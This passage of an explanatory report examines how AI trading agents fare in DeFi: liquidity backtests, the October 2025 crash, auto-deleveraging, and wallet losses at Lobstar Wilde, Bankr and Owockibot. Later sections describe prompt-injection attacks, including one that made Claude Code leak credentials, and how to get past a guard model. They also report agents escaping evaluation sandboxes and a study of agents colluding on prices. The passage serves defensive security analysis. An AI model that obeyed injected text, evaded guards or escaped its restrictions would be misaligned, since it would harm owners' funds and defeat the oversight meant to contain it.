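A historical backtest can instead keep the recorded volume and give the agent a share of the fees. If the agent supplies a share s of the liquidity at the current price, its fees per dollar are (1 − s) times what a tiny position would earn. Suppose a tiny position earns 100 basis points a day in fees and loses 67 to arbitrage. An agent with a third of the liquidity earns only about 67 in fees but still loses about 67, because arbitrageurs trade more against a deeper pool, so it makes no profit. A backtest that leaves the agent's own deposit out of the pool's liquidity will show a profit of 33 basis points for a deposit of any size.

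Better prices in a deeper pool may attract new traders, which would reduce the fall in fees. A developer can estimate this effect from past changes in the pool's liquidity, but can't reproduce it by replaying past trades, because the pool has no record of the traders who would have come.

The agent's deposit also changes the price path. In the example pool, a purchase of 10 ether raised the price to 2,469 dollars. If the agent had doubled both reserves, the same purchase would have raised it only to 2,216 dollars. A backtest on the recorded prices would wrongly show the price leaving a range that ends at 2,400 dollars.

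Moving a large position is harder too. Suppose this agent withdraws its half of the pool and then spends 20,000 dollars on ether in the same pool. The remaining pool holds 200,000 dollars, so the agent pays 10 per cent above the quoted price. It could trade on another exchange, but the backtest would then need that exchange's prices and depth as well.

### Competitors that react

Other providers may copy a profitable range, which reduces everyone's share of the fees. The fastest of them provide liquidity "just in time" by depositing just before a large trade and withdrawing right after it. They collect part of the fee and face little risk from later price changes. Sadeghi and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis in which this practice reduces passive providers' profit per trade by up to 44 per cent.

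Sadeghi and colleagues separated such short-lived liquidity from the rest. In the 0.05 per cent ether–USDC pool on Ethereum, the remaining providers lost 1.51 basis points of volume, compared with 1.15 for the pool as a whole. The margins of error are wide in many pools, but most pools showed a gap in the same direction. The gap was generally smaller on Arbitrum and Base, two faster and cheaper networks. A backtest that uses the pool's average profit would therefore overstate what a slower provider can earn.

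Most language-model agents would be among the slower providers. Sadeghi and colleagues counted liquidity as active only if its owner withdrew it within 20 seconds. In the live trades of Yu and colleagues, Qwen took 151 seconds from decision to executed order. An agent of that speed would count as passive however often it moved its range.

An agent that watches the outside price might still try to withdraw before arbitrageurs trade against the pool, but its withdrawal would have to enter a block ahead of their trades. Milionis and colleagues expect that, if providers and arbitrageurs competed on equal terms, they would bid up transaction fees until the fees cancelled out any savings from withdrawing early. The provider would then lose the money to transaction fees instead of to arbitrageurs.

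Traders could also exploit a predictable rule. If an agent always recentres its range when the price leaves it, a trader could push the price just past the boundary and then trade against the agent's swap. This is profitable only if the gain from that trade exceeds the cost of moving the price, which becomes more likely as the agent's position grows. Past data can't reveal such an attack because nobody was using the rule at the time.

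### Live agents without published returns

We know of no live deployment of a learned or language-model liquidity agent with published returns. The results above all come from simulations or historical data, so they don't measure how much a live agent loses to competitors.

Several developers describe live or working systems. DL News reports that Allora, a company building a network of AI models, has applications managing liquidity on Uniswap. Its co-founder Nick Emmons told the outlet that Allora combines language models with conventional machine learning because language models can make extreme errors with numbers. A misplaced digit in one end of a position's price range could leave the position idle or far too narrow.

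ETHGlobal's *Alps*, a project page from a programming competition, describes a vault on Base whose agent spreads deposits over several Uniswap positions. The agent checks the positions every five minutes and had carried out three sets of rebalancing transactions at the time of writing. Even if all three were correct and independent, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the agent's failure rate would be 63 per cent.

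ETHGlobal's *Team Hydra* presents a more cautious design from the same kind of competition. Five language-model agents track the price, the position's risk and the wider market, and recommend whether to hold, rebalance, collect fees or exit. Fixed rules can block a recommendation, a person decides borderline cases, and ordinary code builds the transaction. These safeguards protect against malformed or plainly excessive moves, but they can still allow a price range that loses money.

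### Risks from the contracts underneath

A liquidity agent also depends on contracts that it doesn't control. In a vault like Alps, these include the vault, Uniswap's contracts and the contract of each token. One of the Alps pools also adjusts its fee using a hook, which is extra code attached to the pool. A fault in any of these could cause a loss even if the agent chose a good range.

The position also depends on the keepers that trigger its transactions. Mancino and Pennella describe vaults that rebalance at fixed times, when a measure such as price deviation crosses a threshold, or when an oracle reports a certain price. Rebalancing at fixed times is predictable but may happen too late, and thresholds require constant monitoring. If a keeper fails, the position can sit outside its range and earn nothing. An outside monitor can detect this by checking for missed rebalances.

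A pooled vault must also value its positions correctly whenever someone deposits. Suppose it has issued 100,000 shares and reports assets of 100,000 dollars, but its liquidity positions are worth 110,000. A newcomer who deposits 10,000 dollars receives 10,000 shares, which are immediately worth 10,909. The existing owners have lost 909 dollars even though the vault made no bad trades. Mancino and Pennella recommend regular updates and conservative valuations to limit such gaps.

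Zbandut and Goldstein (2026), in *Vault as a credit instrument*, divide the risk of lending vaults into three levels. The first covers losses from market mechanics, such as wrong oracle prices or failed liquidations. The second is the quality of the people and procedures that set the vault's parameters, and the third is the code. A liquidity vault that lends out idle funds takes on these lending risks as well. For example, when borrowers have taken everything in a lending pool, the vault can't withdraw its money to open a new range.

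Zbandut and Goldstein state that, at the code level, the probability of failure is superadditive in the depth of dependencies, meaning that a chain of protocols is riskier than the sum of its parts. Faults within individual contracts can't explain this alone, because if five contracts each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is at most 5 per cent. The extra risk must come from faults in the connections, such as when one contract misreads a value that another reports correctly. An audit of each contract on its own can miss such a fault.

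The failure rates are hard to estimate. Zbandut and Goldstein note that DeFi protocols typically have less than five years of history, while research on bank ratings found that estimates for risky borrowers need at least twelve years of default data. Spreading deposits over several vaults reduces risk less than it appears to if the vaults share a weak point. Mancino and Pennella note that one failure can spread through vaults that invest in other vaults and through shared oracles, bridges (services that move assets between blockchains) and curators.

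A failing token can cause a loss even if every contract in the pool works as intended. USDC, for example, temporarily lost its one-dollar value in March 2023. Suppose a dollar token falls to 90 cents while ether stays at $2,000. Arbitrageurs sell the token to the pool until ether costs 2,222 tokens. By then, the position with a range from 1,818 to 2,200 has sold all its ether and holds only the failing token. If the agent reads only the pool's price, it will record a rise in ether's price and may recentre the range. To do so, it would spend half of its remaining tokens buying back ether that the position has just sold.

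## Market stress: the liquidations of October 2025

A dollar token can fall well below the 90 cents in the last example. On 10 October 2025, USDe, which is designed to be worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, but stayed near a dollar on most others. By then, exchanges had already forcibly closed billions of dollars of leveraged positions.

President Trump triggered the crash at 20:50 UTC by threatening, in a social media post, to put a 100 per cent tariff on China. Prices fell, liquidations began, and the forced sales met few buyers. Galaxy, a financial firm with interests in Binance and Hyperliquid, puts the liquidations at more than 19 billion dollars in about a day, nearly twice the previous record, in *Crypto’s Most Violent Flash Crash Yet*. It attributes the crash to high leverage and thin order books. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of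 October 2025* (2025) gives much the same explanation, and neither report links the crash to AI agents. But agents trade under the same exchange rules as people, and exchanges closed or changed many positions under those rules that day.

The total value of the liquidations is uncertain. In *$3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds*, the data company Amberdata counts 9.9 billion dollars by 03:00 UTC the next morning, 6.9 billion of it in the first 40 minutes. Public data probably miss many liquidations. According to The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?*, Binance's feed shows only the latest liquidation per contract in each second. Sources also differ on bitcoin's lowest price. AMINA Bank's *Market Update* (2025) gives 102,000 dollars, while Galaxy gives 106,000 to 107,000.

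### Forced sales on Hyperliquid

Hyperliquid publishes every forced trade, so outsiders can reconstruct what happened there. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, counted 733 million dollars of forced sales that reached the order book after 20:50, 644 million of it in the first 30 minutes. The exchange's backstop fund took over a larger amount directly, 62.6 per cent of all forced selling. In the worst minute, 21:19, the fund absorbed 576 million dollars, while 64 million went to the order book.

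Garcia Seuma also estimated how far the forced sales caused further ones. Suppose each forced dollar lowers the price by a fraction k, and falling prices force sales of ρ dollars per unit of relative decline. Each forced dollar then leads to a further

λ = k × ρ

dollars of forced sales. In the first half-hour, 100 million dollars of forced sales lowered the price by about 0.33 per cent, and a 1 per cent fall forced about 59 million dollars of sales. That makes λ about 0.2. As with the purchases of FEET, the successive rounds add up to 1/(1 − λ), or about 1.24 dollars for each dollar of initial sales. On this estimate, most of the forced selling on Hyperliquid came from the initial shock rather than from a chain reaction.

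A second estimate compares all forced sales with those of the first 30 minutes and gives a λ of 0.12. It treats all forced sales in those 30 minutes as the initial shock, so it would miss a chain reaction that began and ended within them. Both estimates cover only one exchange. Garcia Seuma notes that sales on one exchange affect prices on the others, so the chain reaction across all of them may have been larger.

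Garcia Seuma also looked for measures that could have predicted the severity of seven crypto crashes between 2022 and 2025. Market leverage, order book fragility and the product of the two all failed to predict it. An agent's developer could monitor leverage and fragility and still not know how bad the next crash would be.

### How auto-deleveraging undoes a hedge

If neither the order book nor a reserve fund can absorb a losing position, the exchange closes profitable positions on the opposite side of the market to cover the loss. This is called auto-deleveraging.

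*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who deposits 1,000 dollars and buys 10,000 dollars' worth of a coin. The exchange intends to sell after a 9 per cent fall, but the price drops 12 per cent before it can. The trader has lost 1,200 dollars, 200 more than the deposit. Someone who bet the same amount on a fall has gained 1,200 dollars, but the exchange has only 1,000 to pay them. It can close the gap by ending both positions at a price 10 per cent below the start. The winner then receives 1,000 dollars and has no position left.

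On 10 October, Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions in this way within 12 minutes. Chitra compares the outcome with other ways of sharing the losses and estimates that the exchange took $45 million to $52 million more from winning traders than it needed to. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot check Binance as thoroughly, because it does not publish the account data behind each decision.

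Most exchanges decide whose position to close first by multiplying each account's percentage profit by its leverage, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). A position with a 20 per cent profit scores 100 at five times leverage and 40 at two times. The score does not count anything the trader owns outside the exchange, so the exchange may close a position that was hedging those holdings.

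Suppose an agent owns 10 ether in a wallet and is short 10 ether in perpetual futures, so that it can collect funding payments without betting on the price. If ether falls by 100 dollars, the agent loses 1,000 dollars on its ether and gains 1,000 on the short. But when ether falls to 3,400 dollars, the exchange closes 8 of the 10 ether short under its own rules, even though the agent has made no error. The agent keeps the short's profit up to that point, but 8 of its ether are no longer hedged. If ether then falls to 3,000 dollars, the agent loses 8 × 400 = 3,200 dollars that the full hedge would have offset.

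AMINA Bank reports that ether recovered from 3,400 to 4,140 dollars within days, which would have earned this agent 5,920 dollars. But its owner would still have been exposed to a bet that neither of them chose.

FTI Consulting reports that exchanges reduced or closed some of the best-hedged short positions. BitMEX (2026), the exchange that introduced the ranking formula, found that auto-deleveraging disrupted hedged strategies on several exchanges and led professional market makers to offer less liquidity. This left other traders with thinner order books.

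A developer can prepare for this by deleting most of the short position in a simulation and checking whether the agent detects the change. The agent could then sell the 8 ether or open a new short, which would start at the bottom of the queue because it has no profit yet. An agent that runs every five minutes, as in DX Terminal Pro, would have had only two or three turns to respond during those 12 minutes. But no test can establish when an exchange will close a position or how much of it, because the agent's place in the queue depends on other traders' profits and leverage.

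### One token, two prices

According to Binance's *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures*, the market reached its lowest point at 21:20 to 21:21 UTC, and USDe and two other tokens fell severely after 21:36. One of the other two was WBETH, which represents ether that earns rewards for helping to run the Ethereum network. Galaxy reports that WBETH traded at about 430 dollars on Binance, roughly an eighth of ether's own lowest price.

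Traders had used these tokens as collateral, and Binance valued them at the prices on its own market. If an account needed 8,000 dollars of collateral and held 10,000 USDe, those tokens would count as only 6,500 dollars at a price of 65 cents. The exchange would liquidate the account, even though the tokens were worth nearly 10,000 dollars elsewhere. FTI Consulting concludes that some liquidated positions would have stayed open if Binance had used prices from several venues.

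The exchanges still dispute the cause of the crash. CoinGecko reports that Star Xu, the head of OKX, blamed a Binance promotion that offered 12 per cent a year on USDe. CoinDesk (2026) reports Binance's reply that about 75 per cent of the day's liquidations came before its pricing problems. In Galaxy's timeline, the crash also began before the tokens fell, but their fall then deepened it. Binance says it paid about 283 million dollars to users who had lost positions because of the three tokens.

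A backtest would show the fall in USDe's price only if it used Binance data. An agent that reads prices from another exchange could also treat its collateral as safe while Binance was liquidating it. The harness should therefore show the agent the price the venue uses for liquidations, even if that price looks wrong.

### A price cap at Aave

Aave, a DeFi lending service, avoided the problem by valuing USDe the same as USDT, another dollar token. Galaxy warns that a fixed value like this can hide a real loss. Five months later, a different pricing rule at Aave caused liquidations.

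Aave accepts wstETH as collateral, a token whose value in ether grows slowly as staking rewards accumulate. To prevent anyone from inflating that value and borrowing too much against the token, Aave caps the exchange rate it uses. The cap starts from a recorded rate and date and allows for growth since then.

On 10 March 2026, a newly deployed program called the CAPO Risk Agent updated the rate and the date. The recorded rate was more than a year old and needed to rise by 6.1 per cent, but the contract allowed an increase of at most 3 per cent every three days. The new date was nevertheless set as if the full increase had been made. Since 1.03/1.061 is about 0.971, the cap was roughly 2.9 per cent too low. The *Post-Mortem* by LlamaRisk, a risk adviser to Aave, puts the pricing error at 2.85 per cent and the resulting liquidations at about 26.6 million dollars. The liquidations affected 34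 accounts, according to The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026).

This was a failure of automated risk management, and a hard limit contributed to it. The contract accepted the rate and the date separately, even though they were inconsistent with each other. Neither LlamaRisk nor Chaos Labs, which ran the program, mentions a language model.

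LlamaRisk argues that the program could have caught the error with a simple test, by applying the update to a copy of the blockchain and checking whether the cap fell below the current exchange rate. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* describes the error as a narrow edge case and cites thousands of earlier updates without incident. Those updates are weak evidence about this one, because it was the new program's first and started from an unusually old value. Chaos Labs now plans to add such a test.

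LlamaRisk also recommends asking, before any such program goes live, what would happen if it submitted the most extreme values its limits allow. This is also good advice for trading agents, because nobody has to predict what the agent will do. LlamaRisk has an interest here, since it also asks for a role in approving future updates.

Some Aave users suggested pausing liquidations whenever a price falls abnormally. Chaos Labs objected that this could interfere with the cap, which must sometimes sit below the reported rate to reject a manipulated price.

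### Pausing, closing or handing over

Some trading rules require a stop function, but stopping an agent only prevents it from sending new orders. A paused agent still holds its positions, and nobody adds collateral when prices fall.

Suppose an agent has borrowed 28,000 dollars against 10 ether, and its owner keeps another 5,000 dollars in reserve. The lending contract allows liquidation when the collateral is worth less than 125 per cent of the loan, which happens below 3,500 dollars per ether. Ether then drops from 4,300 to 3,400 dollars. The owner has three options:

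- Pause the agent. A liquidator repays half the loan and takes ether worth 5 per cent more than the repayment.
- Close everything. In a thin market, the 10 ether sell for 3,300 dollars each on average.
- Hand over to a fixed-rule program that repays just enough of the loan to prevent liquidation. This takes 800 dollars at an ether price of 3,400, or 4,000 in total if the price falls to 3,000.

The table shows the value of the remaining assets minus the loan and any money taken from the reserve. If the agent is paused and ether falls to 3,000 dollars, a second liquidation follows on the same terms.

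| Dollars left | Ether recovers to 4,140 | Ether falls to 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 9,500 | 2,680 |
| Close everything | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Fixed-rule program | 13,400 | 2,000 |

Closing everything works best if the price keeps falling, and the fixed-rule program works best if the price recovers, so pausing is not the best option in either case. Closing everything is the worst option in a recovery. In a long decline, the fixed-rule program keeps putting money into a losing position, so it needs a spending limit.

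In a congested market, the owner may not be able to close every position at a reasonable price. FTI Consulting reports that the amount of bitcoin on offer near the best price shrank by more than 90 per cent on major venues on 10 October. If many agents close their positions at once, their sales push the price down further. A hedged agent has to close two positions, and if it buys back its short but then can't sell its ether, it is left with the full price risk.

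The fixed-rule program needs a reliable price, available money and a transaction that goes through. Delphi Digital observes that the reference prices used by many trading desks and decentralised exchanges became unreliable when they were most needed. Money held elsewhere may not arrive in time. FTI Consulting reports that frozen exchange interfaces prevented some traders from managing their positions or moving capital between exchanges, so the reserve should already be on the venue where the agent has its loan. On a busy blockchain, the program must also be able to raise the fee it offers, or a liquidator's transaction may go through before its repayment.

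Pausing needs none of this, so it is useful when the agent is the problem, for example when it keeps buying because of an invented rule. A better design would block new positions but still let a fixed-rule program repay loans and reduce existing positions. Protective orders that the exchange already holds should also stay in place during a pause.

Tests are more reliable for a fixed-rule program than for a language model. They should include a false collateral price, a delayed transaction and a hedge that the exchange has partly closed. FTI Consulting also recommends scenarios in which market depth briefly shrinks by 90 per cent. The program may still fail in a crash that combines these problems in a way nobody tested.

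### Many agents with one model

Agents that share a model may all need help at the same time. In DXAP, median leverage was five times in both calm and volatile markets. If many such agents buy the same coin at a similar price with similar leverage, their liquidation prices will also be close.

Under the formula for λ, forced sales grow more when liquidation prices are close together. Suppose 1,000 agents each hold 5,000 dollars' worth of a small coin, and a sale of 1 million dollars lowers its price by 0.3 per cent. If all the liquidation prices lie within a 2 per cent range, a fall through that range forces 5 million dollars of sales. Then ρ is 5 million/0.02 = 250 million dollars and λ is 0.75, so each initial dollar of forced sales grows to 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 dollars. If the agents' leverage varied enough to spread the liquidation prices over a 40 per cent range, λ would be about 0.04 and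 each initial dollar would grow to only 1.04 dollars.

Tests of a single agent would miss this, but on Hyperliquid, where positions are public, a monitor could add up the positions close to liquidation and signal the harness to reduce leverage. It is unknown whether that total would predict the severity of a crash. Garcia Seuma identifies the map of liquidation prices as the one candidate predictor that the study of seven crashes could not test.

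Some of the evidence that similar agents act alike comes from simulation. The agents that rushed to buy FEET in DX Terminal Pro spent real ether, but no humans traded in that market. Ross and colleagues measured how correlated agents' decisions were in hypothetical market situations, and how those decisions affected prices in a simulated market. Neither result shows how large the effect would be in an open market during a crash.

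Trading algorithms may also learn to avoid competing with each other. DL News mentions a study by researchers at Wharton and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in which AI agents colluded, for example by fixing prices. Those agents were reinforcement-learning programs in a simulated market, so the study does not show that language-model agents collude when they trade real money.

Programs can collude in this way without exchanging messages. For example, two market-making programs might each learn that a lower price attracts customers only until the other program matches it, after which both earn less. They could then keep their prices high. A backtest would not reveal this, but a developer could let two copies learn together and compare their prices with and without a third program that always undercuts them.

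## Three cases of funds lost from an agent's wallet

An agent can also lose money in a calm market, without making a bad trade. In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away tokens it had forgotten it owned, and another, Owockibot, disclosed the keys to its wallet. In May, an attacker got into 14 wallets on Bankr, a trading assistant.

### A tip of 52 million tokens

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, launched Lobstar Wilde on 20 February. It ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that Mao and colleagues cite as an example of designs that give the model control of a wallet's keys or authority to sign with them. Pash, writing as pashpashpash, says in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* that he gave the agent a wallet with $50,000, an X account and access to trading protocols, and let it do whatever it wanted. He mentions no cap on transfers. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have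 Ever Laughed* reports that he advised developers to shape an agent's personality and motivations instead of telling it what not to do.

Strangers soon created a memecoin named after the agent and sent its wallet 5 per cent of the supply. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sent it to people who asked for money on X. On 22 February (the date given in Finder's *What happens to your money*, 2026), a user asked for 4 SOL, about 320 dollars, for an uncle's medical treatment. The agent bought about 300 dollars' worth of the token and sent the user its entire holding, about 52 million tokens.

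ForkLog values the transfer at about 250,000 dollars, SolanaFloor at 441,000 and Pash at 450,000. All three are paper values, based on the price of a token with few buyers. According to SolanaFloor, the recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes for around 40,000 dollars. MEXC's *SOL AI bot misfires, sends $250k LOBSTAR, holder nets ~$6k* (2026) gives about 6,000 dollars, which is what the recipient had left after reinvesting the money and losing most of it.

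If the recipient had sold all the tokens, valued on paper at 441,000 dollars, for 40,000 dollars in one trade with a constant-product pool that charged no fees, the pool would have held only about 44,000 dollars before the sale. The agent could not have sold its tokens for close to 441,000 dollars either, so 40,000 is a better estimate of what it gave away.

### What the restart erased

Pash traces the mistake to a crash. OpenClaw keeps the current conversation in the model's context and longer-term notes in files. When a conversation grows too long, the harness prompts the model to save anything important to the files, then summarises the older messages. In this case, a tool name exceeded a 200-character limit and the model's provider rejected every further request, so the harness could not prompt the model to save anything.

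Pash found that the agent had been inactive for more than six hours and started a new session. The files described the agent's personality and tools, but not its tokens. He told it to catch up by reading its old conversations. It picked up its habit of tipping strangers from these, but did not learn that it already owned a large number of tokens. When it checked its balance after the purchase, it assumed that it had just bought all 52 million tokens.

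The balance was correct, but the agent also needed the balance from before the purchase, or the record of the swap, to work out how much it had bought. A harness that shows the agent its holdings at every turn, as in DX Terminal Pro, would have supplied the earlier balance.

ChainCatcher, a crypto news site, reports a second explanation, in which the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but misplaced the decimal point and sent 52,439,283. Pash's explanation fits better, because the agent sent its whole balance, and a decimal error would match that balance only by coincidence. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes the loss to a misread request, but by Pash's account the agent understood the request and was wrong about its own holdings.

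Some traders suspected a publicity stunt. The incident drew attention to the token, and the agent's wallet earned fees whenever people traded it. That gives Pash a possible motive, but it isn't evidence that he staged the transfer.

Pash learned of the transfer when people on X began tagging him. He doesn't say how long this took, but he could not have reversed the payment even if he had known immediately. The lost tokens came from the agent's wallet, which Pash had funded, but the tokens themselves had been a gift. He says trading fees later raised the wallet's value above $300,000.

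### Testing across a restart

A tester could have run thousands of sessions with this agent and missed the fault if each session began with an empty wallet and ended normally. The fault appeared only because the agent already held the token, lost its memory of holding it in a crash, and then based a payment on its balance.

By the 3/n formula, a tester needs about 30 restarts without a mistake to show with 95 per cent confidence that the agent makes a mistake after fewer than 10 per cent of crashes. If one session in 100 crashes, waiting for 30 crashes would take about 3,000 sessions, but a tester who forces a crash in every session needs only 30 sessions. After each restart, the tester can compare the agent's stated holdings with the blockchain and ask the agent to make a small payment.

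If a crash ends the session after the agent sends a payment but before it records the payment, the agent may pay twice. A tester should therefore interrupt the agent at every step of a transaction, and repeat this with different holdings in the wallet.

Such faults are hard to trace even after a loss. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) explains that agent failures often result from interactions between the model, its memory and outside services, which can hide the root cause. Pash was also running an older version of OpenClaw, and he believes the developers had recently fixed the error behind the crash. A tester using the latest version might never have seen that error.

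### Fourteen wallets at Bankr

Bankr's agent carries out trades that people request in ordinary language. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its bot, according to Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026). On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 wallets. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* says the company first flagged reports of compromised wallets and halted transactions, then later identified the 14. It is unclear how long the thefts had been going on by then.

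The Merkle (2026) reports a loss of at least $170,000. Bitcoinist reports a loss of up to $150,000 from a single wallet and says nobody has confirmed the total. Three addresses linked to the attacker held about $440,000, but some of that money may have come from elsewhere. *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack* also mentions a separate incident on 4 May, which cost roughly $175,000.

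The most widely reported explanation for the May 19 breach is prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone places instructions in text that a model should treat only as information, and the model follows them. Yu Xian, the founder of the security firm SlowMist, said the attacker had exploited the trust between Bankr's bot and Grok, a chatbot that answers posts on X.

If a trading bot accepts Grok's posts as commands, anyone who can influence what Grok writes can also influence the trades. The bot may verify that a post came from Grok's account, but this doesn't show who wanted the trade. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues more generally that authentication establishes a message's origin but does not make its content safe.

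The evidence for this explanation is weak. Yu's post, which The Merkle reproduces, cites a reply from Bankr's own bot, which is a language model's account of the breach rather than the result of an investigation. SlowMist lists the case as prompt injection in its incident database, but Yu founded the firm, so this is hardly independent confirmation. The explanation is also incomplete, because a command from Grok's account should affect only the wallet linked to that account. The attacker would have needed another fault to reach the 14 other wallets.

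Stolen keys are the main alternative explanation. QuillAudits' *The Quill Sentinel May 2026* (2026) lists Bankr among that month's losses from compromised keys. One victim, Austen Allred, said there was no sign that anyone else had logged in to his account, which suggested to him that the attacker had obtained the keys another way. Bankr told affected users to abandon their wallets and create new ones on a clean device. That advice makes most sense if the keys had leaked, but it could also have been a precaution.

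Outsiders can't tell from the blockchain whether the attacker used prompt injection or stolen keys, because a transfer carries a valid signature in either case. Bankr's internal records could settle the question. They should contain a command for each theft if the attacker used prompt injection, but not if the attacker used stolen keys outside Bankr's system.

Bankr promised to reimburse users for all losses. Finder reviewed five retail platforms that offer trading agents and found that all leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer.

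### Owockibot's disclosed keys

Owockibot reportedly lost about $2,100 after it disclosed its wallet keys. It could disclose them only because it could read them, and it didn't need to read them to trade. A separate program can hold the keys, check the transactions the agent proposes and sign those that pass. The agent then can't disclose the keys, though it can still propose a bad trade.

A disclosed key is more dangerous than a single bad payment. Whoever has it can sign transactions without going through the agent, so the harness's checks don't apply to them and pausing the agent doesn't stop them. The owner has to move the remaining funds to a new wallet before the thief takes them. Limits in a vault contract would still apply, unless the disclosed key can change them.

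An agent may disclose a secret by mistake or because of prompt injection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, a programming agent, in which text hidden in a file caused the agent to send credentials to an outsider. The agent normally asked for human approval before running commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one such command.

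### Why known attacks make a weak test

Developers can collect known prompt injections and check that their agent resists them. This helps them find old faults, but provides much less evidence of how the agent will handle new attacks. If developers also use the collection to train the model or adjust a filter, the agent may learn to recognise those examples without becoming better at resisting others.

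Suppose an agent resists all 1,000 attacks in a test. Even if new attacks were no harder to resist, the 3/n formula would still allow up to 0.3 per cent of them to succeed. At that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. One success is enough to steal funds, and automated attempts can cost little.

Real attackers also learn from their failures. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that defences designed to detect instructions hidden in data have failed against attackers who adapt to them. Defences for image-recognition models had earlier failed repeatedly in the same way, once attackers designed inputs to get around them. A better test would give skilled attackers access to the agent and time to refine their attempts. If they fail, that is stronger evidence that the agent is secure, but only against the methods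 they tried.

Adding a second model as a guard helps less than multiplying the two models' failure rates suggests. If one attempt in 100 fools the agent and one in 100 gets past the guard, an attacker would need about 10,000 attempts on average to do both at once by chance. But if the attacker can test the two models separately and combine the successful texts, about 200 attempts may be enough. The position paper cites research in which attacks developed separately against each part got through the combined system.

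### Security outside the model

The paper therefore argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. A separate piece of code, called a reference monitor, should enforce hard limits by checking every action against an explicit policy before the action takes effect. The policy may change with the agent's task, but it must be precise enough for code to enforce. The monitor, the policy and the systems that protect them form the trusted computing base, the part that must work correctly for the agent to be secure.

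The paper proposes three mechanisms, each addressing a different weakness in these cases. One is to separate instructions from data. Databases do this by accepting a command and a user's input separately, so the input can't change the command. A language model reads everything as a single stream of text, and no known method guarantees that it will keep the two apart. If prompt injection caused the losses at Bankr, this separation would have prevented them. It would not have prevented Lobstar Wilde's loss, because that agent initiated the tip itself.

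Another is to give an agent only the permissions it needs for its current task. An agent that hands out small tips doesn't need permission to send its entire balance, and a spending limit would have blocked the transfer. But someone must first decide what amount counts as small. The paper notes that reliably translating ordinary language into formal rules is an unsolved problem, and a monitor will enforce a rule even if it is badly chosen.

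The last mechanism, information-flow control, labels data and restricts where it can go. If a wallet key is labelled "secret", the system can block any public post that might contain it. But once a language model has read the key, nobody can reliably tell which parts of its output depend on the key. To be safe, the system would have to treat everything the model writes afterwards as secret, which would stop the agent from posting at all, so it is simpler to keep the key away from the model.

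The paper applies its principles to 11 real attacks on agents and finds that all 11 violated the rules for information flow. Because the analysis is retrospective, this support is weaker than it sounds. Developers may not be able to predict where the next fault will be from principles that explain every past attack.

A later revision of the paper considers a harder objection, that a capable agent may find a way around the monitor. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions during internal evaluations and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had used a shared software service to reach the internet and communicate between runs that were supposed to be isolated. The paper attributes the failure to restrictions that didn't cover this indirect route. That diagnosis is fair, but an owner can't be sure in advance that no such route remains.

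A trading wallet is easier to guard than a general-purpose computer, because its funds can move only through transactions. If one program holds the key and signs every transaction, the owner can check them all in one place. Some are still hard to judge, because a call to an unfamiliar contract can have effects that the signing program does not predict.

Narrowing the set of permitted actions also can't allow anything the old rules blocked, provided the monitor works correctly. Retraining the model or editing its prompt comes with no similar guarantee, and DXRG's fee warning showed that a prompt edit can have side effects.

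Better models are still worth having. The paper accepts that model-level defences can greatly reduce the number of successful attacks, and a more careful model might have prevented the Lobstar Wilde transfer. The agent held 52 million tokens, nominally worth 441,000 dollars, so 300 dollars would have bought about 36,000 tokens. An agent that compared those two amounts of tokens would have had good reason to stop. But a better model would not have protected the Bankr wallets if the attacker already had their keys.

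## Limits enforced by the wallet or vault contract

A thief with an agent's key can send transactions straight to the blockchain and skip every check on the developer's server. Checks in the contract that holds the money are harder to avoid because every computer in the network runs them, and a transaction that breaks a rule reverts regardless of who sent it or what the model wrote.

### The vault in DX Terminal Pro

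Each vault in DX Terminal Pro gave different powers to its owner and to its operator, the role that DXRG's software used to trade. The owner could withdraw unspent ether, change settings, pause the agent and trigger an emergency sale. The operator could only swap tokens on Uniswap. It could not withdraw funds, change settings, strategies or ownership, or call arbitrary contracts.

Owners could cap each trade at between 5 and 100 per cent of their available ether and set a slippage tolerance between 0.10 and 50 per cent. The contract's documentation lists both settings, but Barton and colleagues call them "backend constraints", so it is unclear whether the contract checked them or only DXRG's server did.

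| Limit | Where it applied | Would it stop a thief with the operator's key? |
|---|---|---|
| No withdrawals, changes of settings or ownership, or calls to arbitrary contracts | Vault contract | Yes |
| Maximum trade size and slippage | Unclear | Only if the contract checked it |
| Permitted tokens and position limits | DXRG's server | Only if the contract repeated the check |
| Sliders and waiting times between trades | Prompt | No |

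A thief who has the operator's key can empty a vault without making a withdrawal. The thief creates a worthless token, puts it in a pool with a little ether, and uses the key to buy the token with the vault's ether. The thief then removes the ether from the pool as its liquidity provider. A list of permitted tokens prevents this, but only if the contract checks the list. To test whether it does, a tester can use the operator's key to send a forbidden purchase directly to the vault on a copy of the blockchain and see whether the transaction reverts.

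Checks on the server are still useful, because they can use data that the contract lacks and reject a bad order before it costs a fee. In a separate internal test by DXRG, Claude 4.6 constructed about 96 per cent of ordinary swaps correctly on its own, and 99.9 per cent with DXRG's harness, which includes checks and retry rules. But the test measured only honest mistakes, and a thief could bypass the harness.

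### Accounts with their own rules

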